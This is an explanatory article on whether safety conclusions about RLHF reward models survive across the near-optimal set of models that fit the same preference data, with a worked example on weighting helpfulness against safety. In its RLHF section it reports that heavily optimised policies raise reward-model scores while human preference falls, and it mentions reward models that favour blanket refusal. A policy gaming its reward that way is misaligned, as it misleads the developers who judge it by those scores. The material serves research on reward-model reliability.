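# Whether safety conclusions hold across all reward models that fit the same preference data

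## How a reward model is fitted and what a safety conclusion about it claims

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring the response. Developers fit reward models to records of human choices between responses, then use the scores in place of human ratings during training, because people could not rate every output. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods for turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

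Because the scores steer what the assistant learns to do, researchers check reward models for safety. For example, they test whether a refusal to help with a crime scores higher than working instructions for committing it. They usually run such checks on one reward model, but many reward models fit the same human choices about equally well, and a finding about one may not be true of the rest. This group of models is called the near-optimal set, or Rashomon set.

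### Preference data

Preference data are a fixed collection of comparisons, each recording which of two responses to a prompt an annotator preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each record as a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Annotators often supply more detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Other projects use graded scales running from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces these to chosen and rejected in practice, so the strength of a preference is usually lost before training begins.

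The labels are judgments on which even careful annotators disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement in an earlier OpenAI project, where most comparisons received only one label. The labels also depend on the instructions. InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who, when judging responses to self-harm requests, favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is of no use to someone in another country.

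### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward model and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give a 50% probability that the annotator picks y₁, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks y₁.

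Training minimises a loss that follows from this formula. For one comparison, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). It is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points, 0.69 when the two responses tie, and 2.13 when the preferred response trails by two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies this loss as the negative log-likelihood of the data, so the reward model with the lowest loss is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) equivalently describes training as adjusting the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data. If one kind of response beats another 73 times in 100, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.73, and a more confident prediction fits worse.

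The method has changed little. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes the standard version as a transformer (the usual neural network for text) that outputs its score at the final token of the response and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on a fixed dataset. Training produces one set of network weights, the fitted optimum. For a large network, these weights are not strictly optimal, because developers stop training early to avoid overfitting. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was trained for a single pass over its data because further passes quickly made its validation loss worse.

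### What developers do with the scores

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for reward models: selecting training data, training a policy, and ranking outputs when the system is in use. A policy is an AI system that is trained to produce high-scoring outputs, or whose high-scoring outputs are selected. Most safety questions concern the last two uses.

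Ranking usually means best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of responses users see without changing the policy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) bounds the shift using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it selects the top response whether it leads by a hundredth of a point or by ten points.

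RLHF changes the policy. Starting from a policy π₀ that already imitates good responses, a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and β sets its strength. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* says the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The objective has an exact solution, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to derive direct preference optimisation, a method that fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In this solution, which PPO only approximates, π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), so training multiplies the odds between two responses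 by exp(difference in scores/β). The summarisation project set β to 0.05 and InstructGPT set it to 0.02, values small enough to turn slight differences in score into large differences in behaviour.

The penalty can limit how much a policy exploits a reward model's errors, but it does not correct them, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. In the summarisation project, labellers judged that policies improved when they moved a little from the starting policy. With more optimisation, quality fell but the predicted scores did not, and eventually higher scores went with lower human preference.

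### Claims about scores and claims about policies

A safety conclusion is a checkable claim about either a reward model or a policy optimised against it. These two kinds of claim should be kept separate because evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

Testing a claim about a reward model's scores requires only a set of prompts and responses. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, includes pairs in which the reward model should score a refusal higher and pairs in which it should score a helpful answer higher. The second kind catches models that reward refusing everything. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), sets one correct response against three wrong ones on 450 safety prompts, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The leading models reach between 88% and 97%. These results depend on the prompts used. One reward model built on Mistral-7B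 reached 99% on one of the refusal sets in the original RewardBench and 61.8% on another, Do Not Answer.

Claims about a policy describe behaviour after selection or training. For example, Mu and colleagues report that a policy trained with their method scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety with usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety labels. Checking such a claim requires producing the policy and grading its responses.

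A reward model that scores well on a benchmark may not produce a good policy. One reason is that benchmarks use stored responses, whereas during RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this mismatch can make benchmark accuracy misleading. Measured correlations between benchmark scores and policy performance vary widely. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.21 for RewardBench, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative one among top models. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models with their newer benchmark, but this was for best-of-16 selection on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual recall, none of which measures safety. When they ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, the benchmark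 separated poor reward models from decent ones but did little more. Some high scorers did badly when the reward model and the policy had been built from different fine-tuned versions of the same language model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct test on safety in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped and treated each in turn as the true human preference. On safety prompts, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.69 under best-of-n and 0.53 under PPO. Accuracy therefore predicted policy performance only moderately, and across their experiments reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. The setting is synthetic, so the exact values deserve little weight.

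### Why the checks stop at one model

Developers need one reward model to train against, and they usually discard the alternatives before anyone examines them for safety. The summarisation team trained between three and ten copies of each reward model from different random seeds and kept the copy that did best on validation data, because the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer affected the results. This suggests that the preference data did not fully determine the reward model. The InstructGPT team used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. Malik and colleagues trained many reward models, but their detailed results give the top scorer across seeds and settings for each combination of base model and training data. These are sensible ways to get a good reward model, but they don't show whether the runners-up would have passed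 the same safety check.

Testing a claim about policies across several reward models also takes a lot of compute, because a policy must be trained with each one. Training one 6.7-billion-parameter policy took the summarisation team about 320 GPU-days, so doing this for ten reward models would have taken nearly nine GPU-years. Researchers also select among the trained policies. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), they shortlisted four high-scoring checkpoints from each training run and chose the final policy by win rate and manual inspection. Wen and colleagues add that bad behaviour in a finished policy does not show whether the reward model or the optimisation caused it.

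### A worked example

A reward model with two adjustable numbers is enough to show what is at stake. Let

reward = w_h × helpfulness + w_s × safety,

where w_h and w_s are weights that training must find. Real systems contain rewards of this form. Mu and colleagues add to an ordinary helpfulness score a weighted sum of up to 23 features, such as the probability that a response refuses or that it uses judgmental language, and fit the weights to ranked responses.

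Suppose the preference data consist of 104 comparisons. In 100 of them, the two responses differ by one unit of helpfulness and are equally safe. In the other four, they differ by one unit of safety and are equally helpful.

| The responses differ by | Comparisons | Wins for the better response | Best-fitting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| one unit of helpfulness | 100 | 73 | w_h = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99 |
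| one unit of safety | 4 | 3 | w_s = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

The weights are set by matching the predicted win rates to the observed ones. In a helpfulness comparison the scores differ by exactly w_h, so the predicted win rate is σ(w_h), and the loss is lowest when σ(w_h) = 0.73. Similarly, σ(w_s) = 0.75. At these values the loss summed over all 104 comparisons is 60.58, and no other pair of weights gives a lower loss.

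Two safety conclusions can be tested at this optimum. The first is that safety is rewarded, meaning that w_s is above 0. It holds, since w_s is 1.10. The second is that a refusal scores higher than a harmful answer that is one unit more helpful and one unit less safe. The difference between their rewards is w_s minus w_h, so this conclusion requires w_s to be above w_h. It also holds, but by only 0.10, which corresponds to a 52.6% chance that an annotator would prefer the refusal. None of the 104 comparisons sets helpfulness against safety, so the second conclusion depends entirely on combining two weights that the data estimate separately, and w_s is estimated from only four labels. If one of the three labels favoring safety had gone the other way, w_s would be 0 and neither conclusion would hold.

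Both are claims about scores. A reward model that correctly scores refusal higher can still yield a policy that mostly complies or one that mostly refuses, depending on choices made after it was fitted. Suppose the starting policy can give only these two responses and refuses 1% of the time. Best-of-16 selection returns a refusal whenever at least one of the 16 samples is a refusal, which happens for about 15% of prompts. RLHF with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of refusing by about 8, giving a refusal rate of 7.5%. At β = 0.02 the multiplier is about 181 and the refusal rate is 65%. If w_s were slightly below w_h instead, all three refusal rates would fall below the initial 1%.

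Other pairs of weights fit the 104 comparisons nearly as well as 0.99 and 1.10. Do those pairs also reward safety, and do they still give the refusal the highest score?

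## Differences between reward models that no amount of the same data can reveal

More labels would narrow the range of weights that fit the worked example, but even unlimited comparisons of the same kind would leave more than one reward function possible. Statisticians call this partial identifiability. The feasible set contains every reward function that exactly satisfies all the constraints the feedback imposes. Some differences between these functions never affect a policy, while others change whether the policy should refuse.

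### A constant for each prompt

Take any reward model r and add to its scores a quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The two reward models predict the same probability for every comparison, so they have the same loss on every dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

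For most training purposes this ambiguity is harmless. In the worked example, the refusal scores 1.10 and the harmful answer 0.99. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the predicted preference between them nor the refusal rates under best-of-16 selection and RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such shifts never change the result of RLHF with a KL penalty. Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x multiplies each response's weight by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are normalized.

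The constant does matter when scores are compared across prompts or against a fixed threshold. If developers kept only responses scoring above 3 as training data, they would discard both responses under the original scores but keep both, including the harmful answer, after the shift. Preference data therefore cannot support a safety conclusion such as "every answer to a weapons question scores below zero", even if it holds for the fitted optimum. The constant does not affect benchmarks that compare responses to the same prompt.

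### Responses that annotators never compare

Prompt constants are one case of a wider rule. Preference data can be drawn as a graph in which each response is a point and each compared pair is a line. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are unique up to one added constant if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own constant. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt is at least one separate piece. A single prompt can also contain several pieces, and the choice of constants can then change the answer to a safety question.

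Suppose all the helpfulness comparisons in the worked example set a detailed harmful answer against a vague one, and all the safety comparisons set a clean refusal against a refusal that leaks a dangerous detail. Suppose also that annotators label millions of each and the win rates stay at 73% and 75%. If each response has its own score, the following scores fit perfectly for any value of k:

| Response | Score | Score if k = −2 | Score if k = 1 |
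|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Vague harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean refusal | 1.10 + k | −0.90 | 2.10 |
| Leaky refusal | k | −2 | 1 |

Both harmful answers score higher than both refusals when k = −2, and lower when k = 1. If a starting policy chooses between the detailed answer and the clean refusal, and refuses 1% of the time, RLHF with β = 0.05 makes it refuse almost never when k = −2 and almost always when k = 1. Comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer would connect the two groups and determine k, but more comparisons within each group would not.

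The linear reward in the worked example also fixes k, but only by assuming that the same two weights apply to every response. A weight learned by comparing harmful answers therefore also counts when a harmful answer is compared with a refusal. Under this assumption, unlimited comparisons would leave only one possible value each for w_h and w_s. Neural reward models lie somewhere between a free score for each response and a strict formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theorems do not carry over directly, because one network must score every prompt and response. Similar responses share parameters, which links groups that annotators never compared. The network will return a definite score for the refusal, but the score does not show whether it rests on labels or on how the network generalises.

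### What different kinds of feedback leave open

The noise in Bradley-Terry labels carries information about the size of the differences between scores. If a person ranks three outcomes as bad, fair and good, scores of 0, 1 and 2 fit that ranking as well as scores of 0, 1.5 and 2. An annotator who always picks the better outcome would produce identical labels under both sets of scores, and under any others in the same order. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model would pick fair over bad 73% of the time under the first set and 82% under the second, so enough labels would distinguish the two.

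The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter whenever a policy has to choose under uncertainty. An action that leads to the good outcome 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time is worth 1.2 on average. That beats a guaranteed fair outcome if the fair outcome is worth 1, but not if it is worth 1.5. Scale also matters in RLHF. Doubling every score in the worked example would raise the refusal rate at β = 0.05 from 7.5% to 39%, but it would not change best-of-n selection.

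Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined about the reward function even with unlimited data. They treat a source of feedback as a function from reward functions to data, and an application as a function from reward functions to results, such as optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless for an application if any two reward functions that give the same data also give the same result. Similarly, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) counts a model of human preference as identifiable if unlimited preferences allow a learner to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the reward values differ.

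Skalse and colleagues study multi-step tasks in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward for each move. Their results center on two changes to the reward function.

Potential shaping gives each state a credit Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and an agent goes from a start to a midpoint to an end, earning 0 and then 1, the discounted total is 0.9. If the midpoint has a credit of 10 and the other states have none, the rewards become 9 and −9, and the total is still 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9. The two reward functions always have the same optimal policies, even though one gives the second move a reward of 1 and the other gives it −9.

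Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. It doesn't change the best policy as long as the probability of each outcome stays the same.

| Feedback, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total reward of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with no credit for starting states; rewards for unreachable moves | Yes |
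| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal credit for all starting states; rewards for unreachable moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scale; in some environments, any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero; rewards for impossible moves | Not always |
| The policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping; redistribution | Yes |
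| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |

The noisy comparisons here follow the Bradley-Terry form, and annotators may compare trajectories from different starting states, so the data leave a single additive constant undetermined, shared by all trajectories. Annotators who rate language-model outputs compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

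The results are fairly reassuring for a policy that stays in the environment where annotators gave their feedback, but much less so for one deployed elsewhere. Suppose an action leads to harm half the time and to a benefit half the time, and holding back is worth 0.5. The true rewards are −1 for the harm and +1 for the benefit, so the action is worth 0 on average and the expert usually holds back. A reward function that gives +9 to the harm and −9 to the benefit has the same average and predicts the same behaviour. If the policy is then deployed where the action causes harm 90% of the time, the action is worth −0.8 under the true rewards and +7.2 under the alternative rewards. A policy optimised for the alternative rewards would choose the action, although no demonstration from the original environment could have ruled those rewards out.

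Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that redistributing reward among an action's outcomes can give the action any average value in a new environment where the odds of those outcomes differ. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem because annotators see the outcomes. But they don't constrain the reward in situations that no trajectory in the training environment could reach, and there the learned scores depend mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises. Combining types of feedback can help, but most of the types that Skalse and colleagues studied have similar gaps within one environment, so they suggest collecting feedback from several.

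### Ambiguity from the model of the annotator

These theorems assume that annotators choose in the way the learning algorithm supposes. Relaxing that assumption adds ambiguity of a more troublesome kind. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets the log-odds of a choice depend on three quantities:

log-odds = d + a × Δ.

Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would find after careful thought. The multiplier a, which cannot be negative, measures how much of that difference the annotator notices. The term d is a default unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of choosing the shorter response or the one on the left. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where a = 1 and d = 0.

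Suppose developers fill the gap in the worked example by having annotators compare the refusal directly with the harmful answer, and the refusal wins 60% of a million comparisons. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At least three explanations fit this result equally well.

| Account | Attention a | Default d | Reward difference Δ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators see everything and it is a close call | 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
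| The refusal is far better, but annotators mostly miss the danger | 0.1 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| The harmful answer is better, but annotators favour refusals by habit | 1 | 1.41 | −1 | 0.41 |

The labels reveal only the sum d + a × Δ, not the default d, the attention a and the reward difference Δ separately. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice rates exactly. More labels of the same kind, a larger network or a Bayesian prior cannot determine which rewards are correct without an additional assumption about annotators. If defaults are known to be zero, the labels reveal the direction of each individual preference but not its size. Size matters for safety because a subtle danger that annotators overlook produces the same near-even split as a trivial difference.

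Uneven attention can also make a Bradley-Terry model rank responses wrongly. In an example from Xing, three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B and A to C with log-odds of only 0.1, but they prefer B to C with log-odds of 0.5 because they easily notice C's flaw when comparing it with B. The majority is right about every pair. But if annotators see the three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model puts B first. With enough data, every Bradley-Terry reward model that fits well would make this mistake, so agreement among reward models doesn't rule out an error in the annotator model they share.

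Some failures of this type can be detected in the choices. If a single score explained the choices in the example, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C would equal those of A over C, but 0.1 + 0.5 is not 0.1. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of language models. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that no single score per model fits the votes. The misfit is small, though, and pooling different voters and prompts could have caused it just as well as limited attention. The test also can't detect a consistent habit, such as every annotator giving familiar formats the same bonus, because the bonus becomes part of the fitted reward.

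Other measurements can supply information that preference labels lack. In a perceptual task with 25 participants and 31,854 trials, the choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference between two options (0.0001 bits). Response times contained more (0.035 bits), and participants chose faster when the difference was larger. The participants were judging the angles of bars, so these figures may not apply to judgments about the safety of text, but annotation platforms could easily record response times.

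Annotators of longer tasks may also judge something other than the total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the goal earns 50. One route collects more points within the clip that annotators see, so people who add up the points prefer it. The other consists of the best possible moves toward the goal, so people who judge the quality of the decisions prefer it, even though they have the same reward function. An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption about how annotators judge will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible label. The distinction mostly disappears when annotators compare single responses from a language model, but it could return as developers collect preferences over long conversations or tasks.

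Annotators may also decline to choose because two aims conflict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds an "incomparable" label and learns a separate reward for each aim. The label shows where the aims conflict, but the rewards are then ambiguous by more than an added constant. In this model, the probability of each label depends on the sum of one option's advantages across the aims and on how unevenly those advantages are spread. With two aims, swapping the two rewards changes neither quantity, so the labels alone cannot show which learned reward represents safety.

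### One uncertain person or two opposed groups

A 60% win rate for the refusal could mean that every annotator is unsure and picks it six times in ten, or that 60% of annotators always pick it and the other 40% never do. A dataset that pools the labels without recording who gave them looks the same in both cases. The single reward model that best fits this data scores the refusal 0.41 points higher, which describes an unsure annotator reasonably well but doesn't describe anyone in the divided group.

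*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes representing such a population with several weighted reward models. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Here, a model with weight 0.6 that favours refusal and a model with weight 0.4 that favours compliance would together be perfectly calibrated. A single reward model used only to rank responses would give the refusal 100% support, for a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed to reduce the average squared error to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with every preference rate known, so they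 use an approximate method that adds one reward model at a time to reduce the remaining error. They report that the resulting collections are better calibrated than the best possible single ranking.

A calibrated reward model matches the annotators' preference rates, but it does not reveal which annotators hold which views. Suppose annotators split evenly on whether a system should refuse a question about drug doses, and also on whether it should refuse one about picking locks. Half of them might want both refusals and half neither, or half might want only the first refusal and half only the second. The preference rates are 50% on both questions in either case, but a system that refuses both would satisfy half the annotators in the first case and none in the second. Infinitely many mixtures of these two populations would also fit the data. Distinguishing them would require each annotator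 to judge both questions and each label to identify who gave it.

A set of reward models can therefore represent either uncertainty about one shared standard or disagreement between people. If it represents uncertainty, better data should shrink the set, and a developer might reasonably look for [a policy that does acceptably under the worst remaining model]. If people disagree, better data will measure the split more precisely without removing it, and the models that fail a safety check may accurately reflect what some people want. Halpern and colleagues show that a set can drop its most extreme models with limited loss of calibration, but deciding which views to drop means choosing whose preferences count.

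The two kinds of set also have different members. In the 60/40 case, the best single reward model has an average loss of 0.673 per comparison. A reward model that matches the minority view by the same margin, with compliance ahead by 0.41 points, has a loss of 0.754. With a million comparisons, that gap is large enough to exclude it from any reasonably strict near-optimal set, so a search for reward models that fit the pooled labels well would miss the view held by the 40%.

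### Different weights, same reward model

Neural networks with different weights can compute the same function, so candidate reward models should be counted by function, not by weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input z by b, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by c. With b = 3 and c = 2, its output is 6z for positive inputs and zero otherwise. Any other positive b and c whose product is 6, such as b = 1 and c = 6, give the same function, so infinitely many settings of the weights represent a single reward model.

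Reordering the hidden units in a layer also leaves the output unchanged, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing connections. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Real reward models have thousands of units in each of many layers, so an enormous number of parameter settings produce exactly the same outputs.

Two networks with very different weights may therefore agree about every response, so the distance between their weights is a poor measure of their disagreement. It is better to compare the scores they give to the same responses to the same prompts. Subtracting each network's average score for each prompt, taken over those same responses, also removes the prompt constants. Any remaining difference is in how the two reward models compare the responses.

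## How large the set of near-optimal reward models is

Real preference data are finite, so they leave more reward models in play than the exact ambiguities described so far. Some models fit a little worse than the fitted optimum, but by so little that the data give no good reason to reject them. The near-optimal set contains all of them:

{θ : L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε}.

Here θ is a setting of the reward model's parameters, L(θ) is its loss summed over all comparisons, θ̂ is the fitted optimum and ε is the tolerance. The set is also called the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

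Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, measure the gap in loss from the model with the lowest loss in its class. Developers who stop training early never reach that model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) instead measures the gap from a reference model that performs satisfactorily, so the set can include models that fit better than the reference.

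### Near-optimal weights in the worked example

Take a tolerance of 1.92 on the summed loss. Changing w_s alone does not affect the 100 helpfulness comparisons. The four safety comparisons contribute

3 ln(1 + e^(−w_s)) + ln(1 + e^(w_s)),

which is 2.25 at the optimum and may rise to 4.17. That allows any w_s from about −0.95 to 4.1. The same calculation for w_h gives a much narrower range, 0.57 to 1.45, because it rests on 100 labels.

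Both safety conclusions hold at the optimum, but each fails for some models in this set. A model with w_s = −0.9 gives higher scores to less safe responses. One with w_s = 0.5 and w_h = 0.99 rewards safety but scores the harmful answer above the refusal. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the refusal ranges from 12% to 96% across the set, compared with 52.6% at the optimum.

The answer depends heavily on the tolerance:

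| Tolerance on summed loss | Per comparison | Range of w_s | Does every model reward safety? | Does every model score the refusal higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.00003 | 1.01 to 1.19 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.60 to 1.64 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.02 to 2.40 | Yes | No |
| 1.92 | 0.018 | −0.95 to 4.1 | No | No |
| 3.00 | 0.029 | −1.5 to 5.2 | No | No |

Setting the two weights equal, at about 1.00, raises the summed loss by only 0.004, so the claim that the refusal scores higher fails at almost any tolerance. The claim that safety is rewarded holds for tolerances up to 0.52, because setting w_s to zero raises the loss by that amount.

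### Choosing the tolerance

The value 1.92 comes from the likelihood-ratio test, and is half the test's 5% critical value of 3.84. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the dataset is large, fixing one weight at its true value and refitting the others raises the summed loss above its minimum by more than 1.92 in only 5% of datasets. The range from −0.95 to 4.1 is therefore a 95% confidence interval for w_s, but only a rough one, since four labels are not a large dataset. Claims about several weights at once need a higher threshold, which is 3.00 for two weights and 17.6 for 23, the largest number of features that Mu and colleagues combined in their reward.

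Many definitions of the near-optimal set use the average loss instead of the sum, which can be misleading when safety comparisons are rare. In the worked example, ignoring safety completely raises the average loss by 0.005 per comparison. A tolerance of 0.01 on the average loss would therefore include models with w_s = 0, even if developers collected a million comparisons in the same proportions. A tolerance on the summed loss would exclude them, because the total increase in loss grows with the number of comparisons.

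Tolerances can also be relative. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) allows either a fixed amount or a percentage of the reference model's loss. With a percentage tolerance, noisier helpfulness labels would give w_s more room to vary, because most of the loss in the worked example comes from annotators disagreeing about helpfulness.

Developers can also use held-out accuracy to set the tolerance. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment. Developers can estimate that width from confidence intervals for performance on new data. But accuracy can miss large differences between reward models. With any two positive weights, the reward model ranks the winner higher in the same 76 of the 104 comparisons, whether w_s is 0.01 or 100. Making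 w_s negative adds only two errors, so a tolerance of two percentage points would admit every value of w_s. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error of a 73% accuracy is already 1.4 points. Marx and colleagues also warn that the set of models with near-optimal loss can be quite different from the set with near-optimal accuracy.

For neural reward models, developers can measure how much the loss varies when they retrain with a new random seed. If the losses from ten runs of the same recipe differ by 0.01, it would be arbitrary to reject another model because its loss is 0.005 higher. But the spread depends on what changes between runs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 classifiers, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights often spread the accuracies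 more widely than changing the order of the data or which units were randomly dropped during training.

A developer could also set several tolerances at once. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) uses a definition that requires models to perform similarly on every metric in a list. For a reward model, the list could include the loss on safety comparisons alone. Limiting that loss to within 0.5 of its lowest value would remove every model with w_s at or below zero from the worked example. But this limit would be hard to justify, because annotators with no preference would still have a 31% chance of choosing the safer response in at least three of four comparisons. The labels therefore do not support the agreement that the stricter tolerance would produce among the remaining models.

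No single tolerance ε is right for every purpose, so Marx and colleagues compute their results over a range of tolerances, which shows whether a small change in ε would change the answer. Reporting the smallest tolerance at which a safety conclusion fails is more informative than reporting only whether it holds at one chosen tolerance.

### The choice of model class

The near-optimal set contains only the kinds of model the developer chose to consider, so its size can vary even when the labels stay the same. If the worked example used a single weight for both helpfulness and safety, that weight would lie between 0.58 and 1.45 at a tolerance of 1.92, and every near-optimal model would reward safety. If each response had its own score instead, the gap between refusals and harmful answers could take any value, as in the earlier example with disconnected comparisons.

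Ewald and colleagues extended the near-optimal set to cover several model classes, such as linear models, decision trees and neural networks. They found that the amount of disagreement in this wider set can differ from the amount within a single class, and that a feature's importance can vary substantially between classes. Agreement throughout a set may therefore reflect the chosen class more than the data. For reward models, the class is defined partly by the base language model and the training recipe, and developers usually fix both before they look at alternatives.

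### The shape and volume of the set

Near the optimum, a smooth loss looks like a bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, H follows from a formula in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024). Each comparison's contribution to the slope of the log-likelihood is the difference in features between its two responses, multiplied by the gap between the label and the predicted probability p. Differentiating again shows that each comparison adds curvature equal to p(1 − p) times the square of the feature difference (for several features, the matrix of products). For a given feature difference, comparisons that the model expects to be close therefore constrain the weights most.

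In the worked example, the curvature is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.71 for w_h and 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75 for w_s. The near-optimal set is roughly an ellipse that extends √(2ε/19.71) = 0.44 to each side of the optimum along w_h and √(2ε/0.75) = 2.26 along w_s. With d weights it is an ellipsoid with

volume = V_d × (2ε)^(d/2) / √det H,

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, or π when d = 2. The formula gives an area of 3.14, while the true area is about 3.4. The ellipse runs from −1.2 to 3.4 along w_s instead of from −0.95 to 4.1, because the loss rises more slowly for large positive weights than the bowl suggests.

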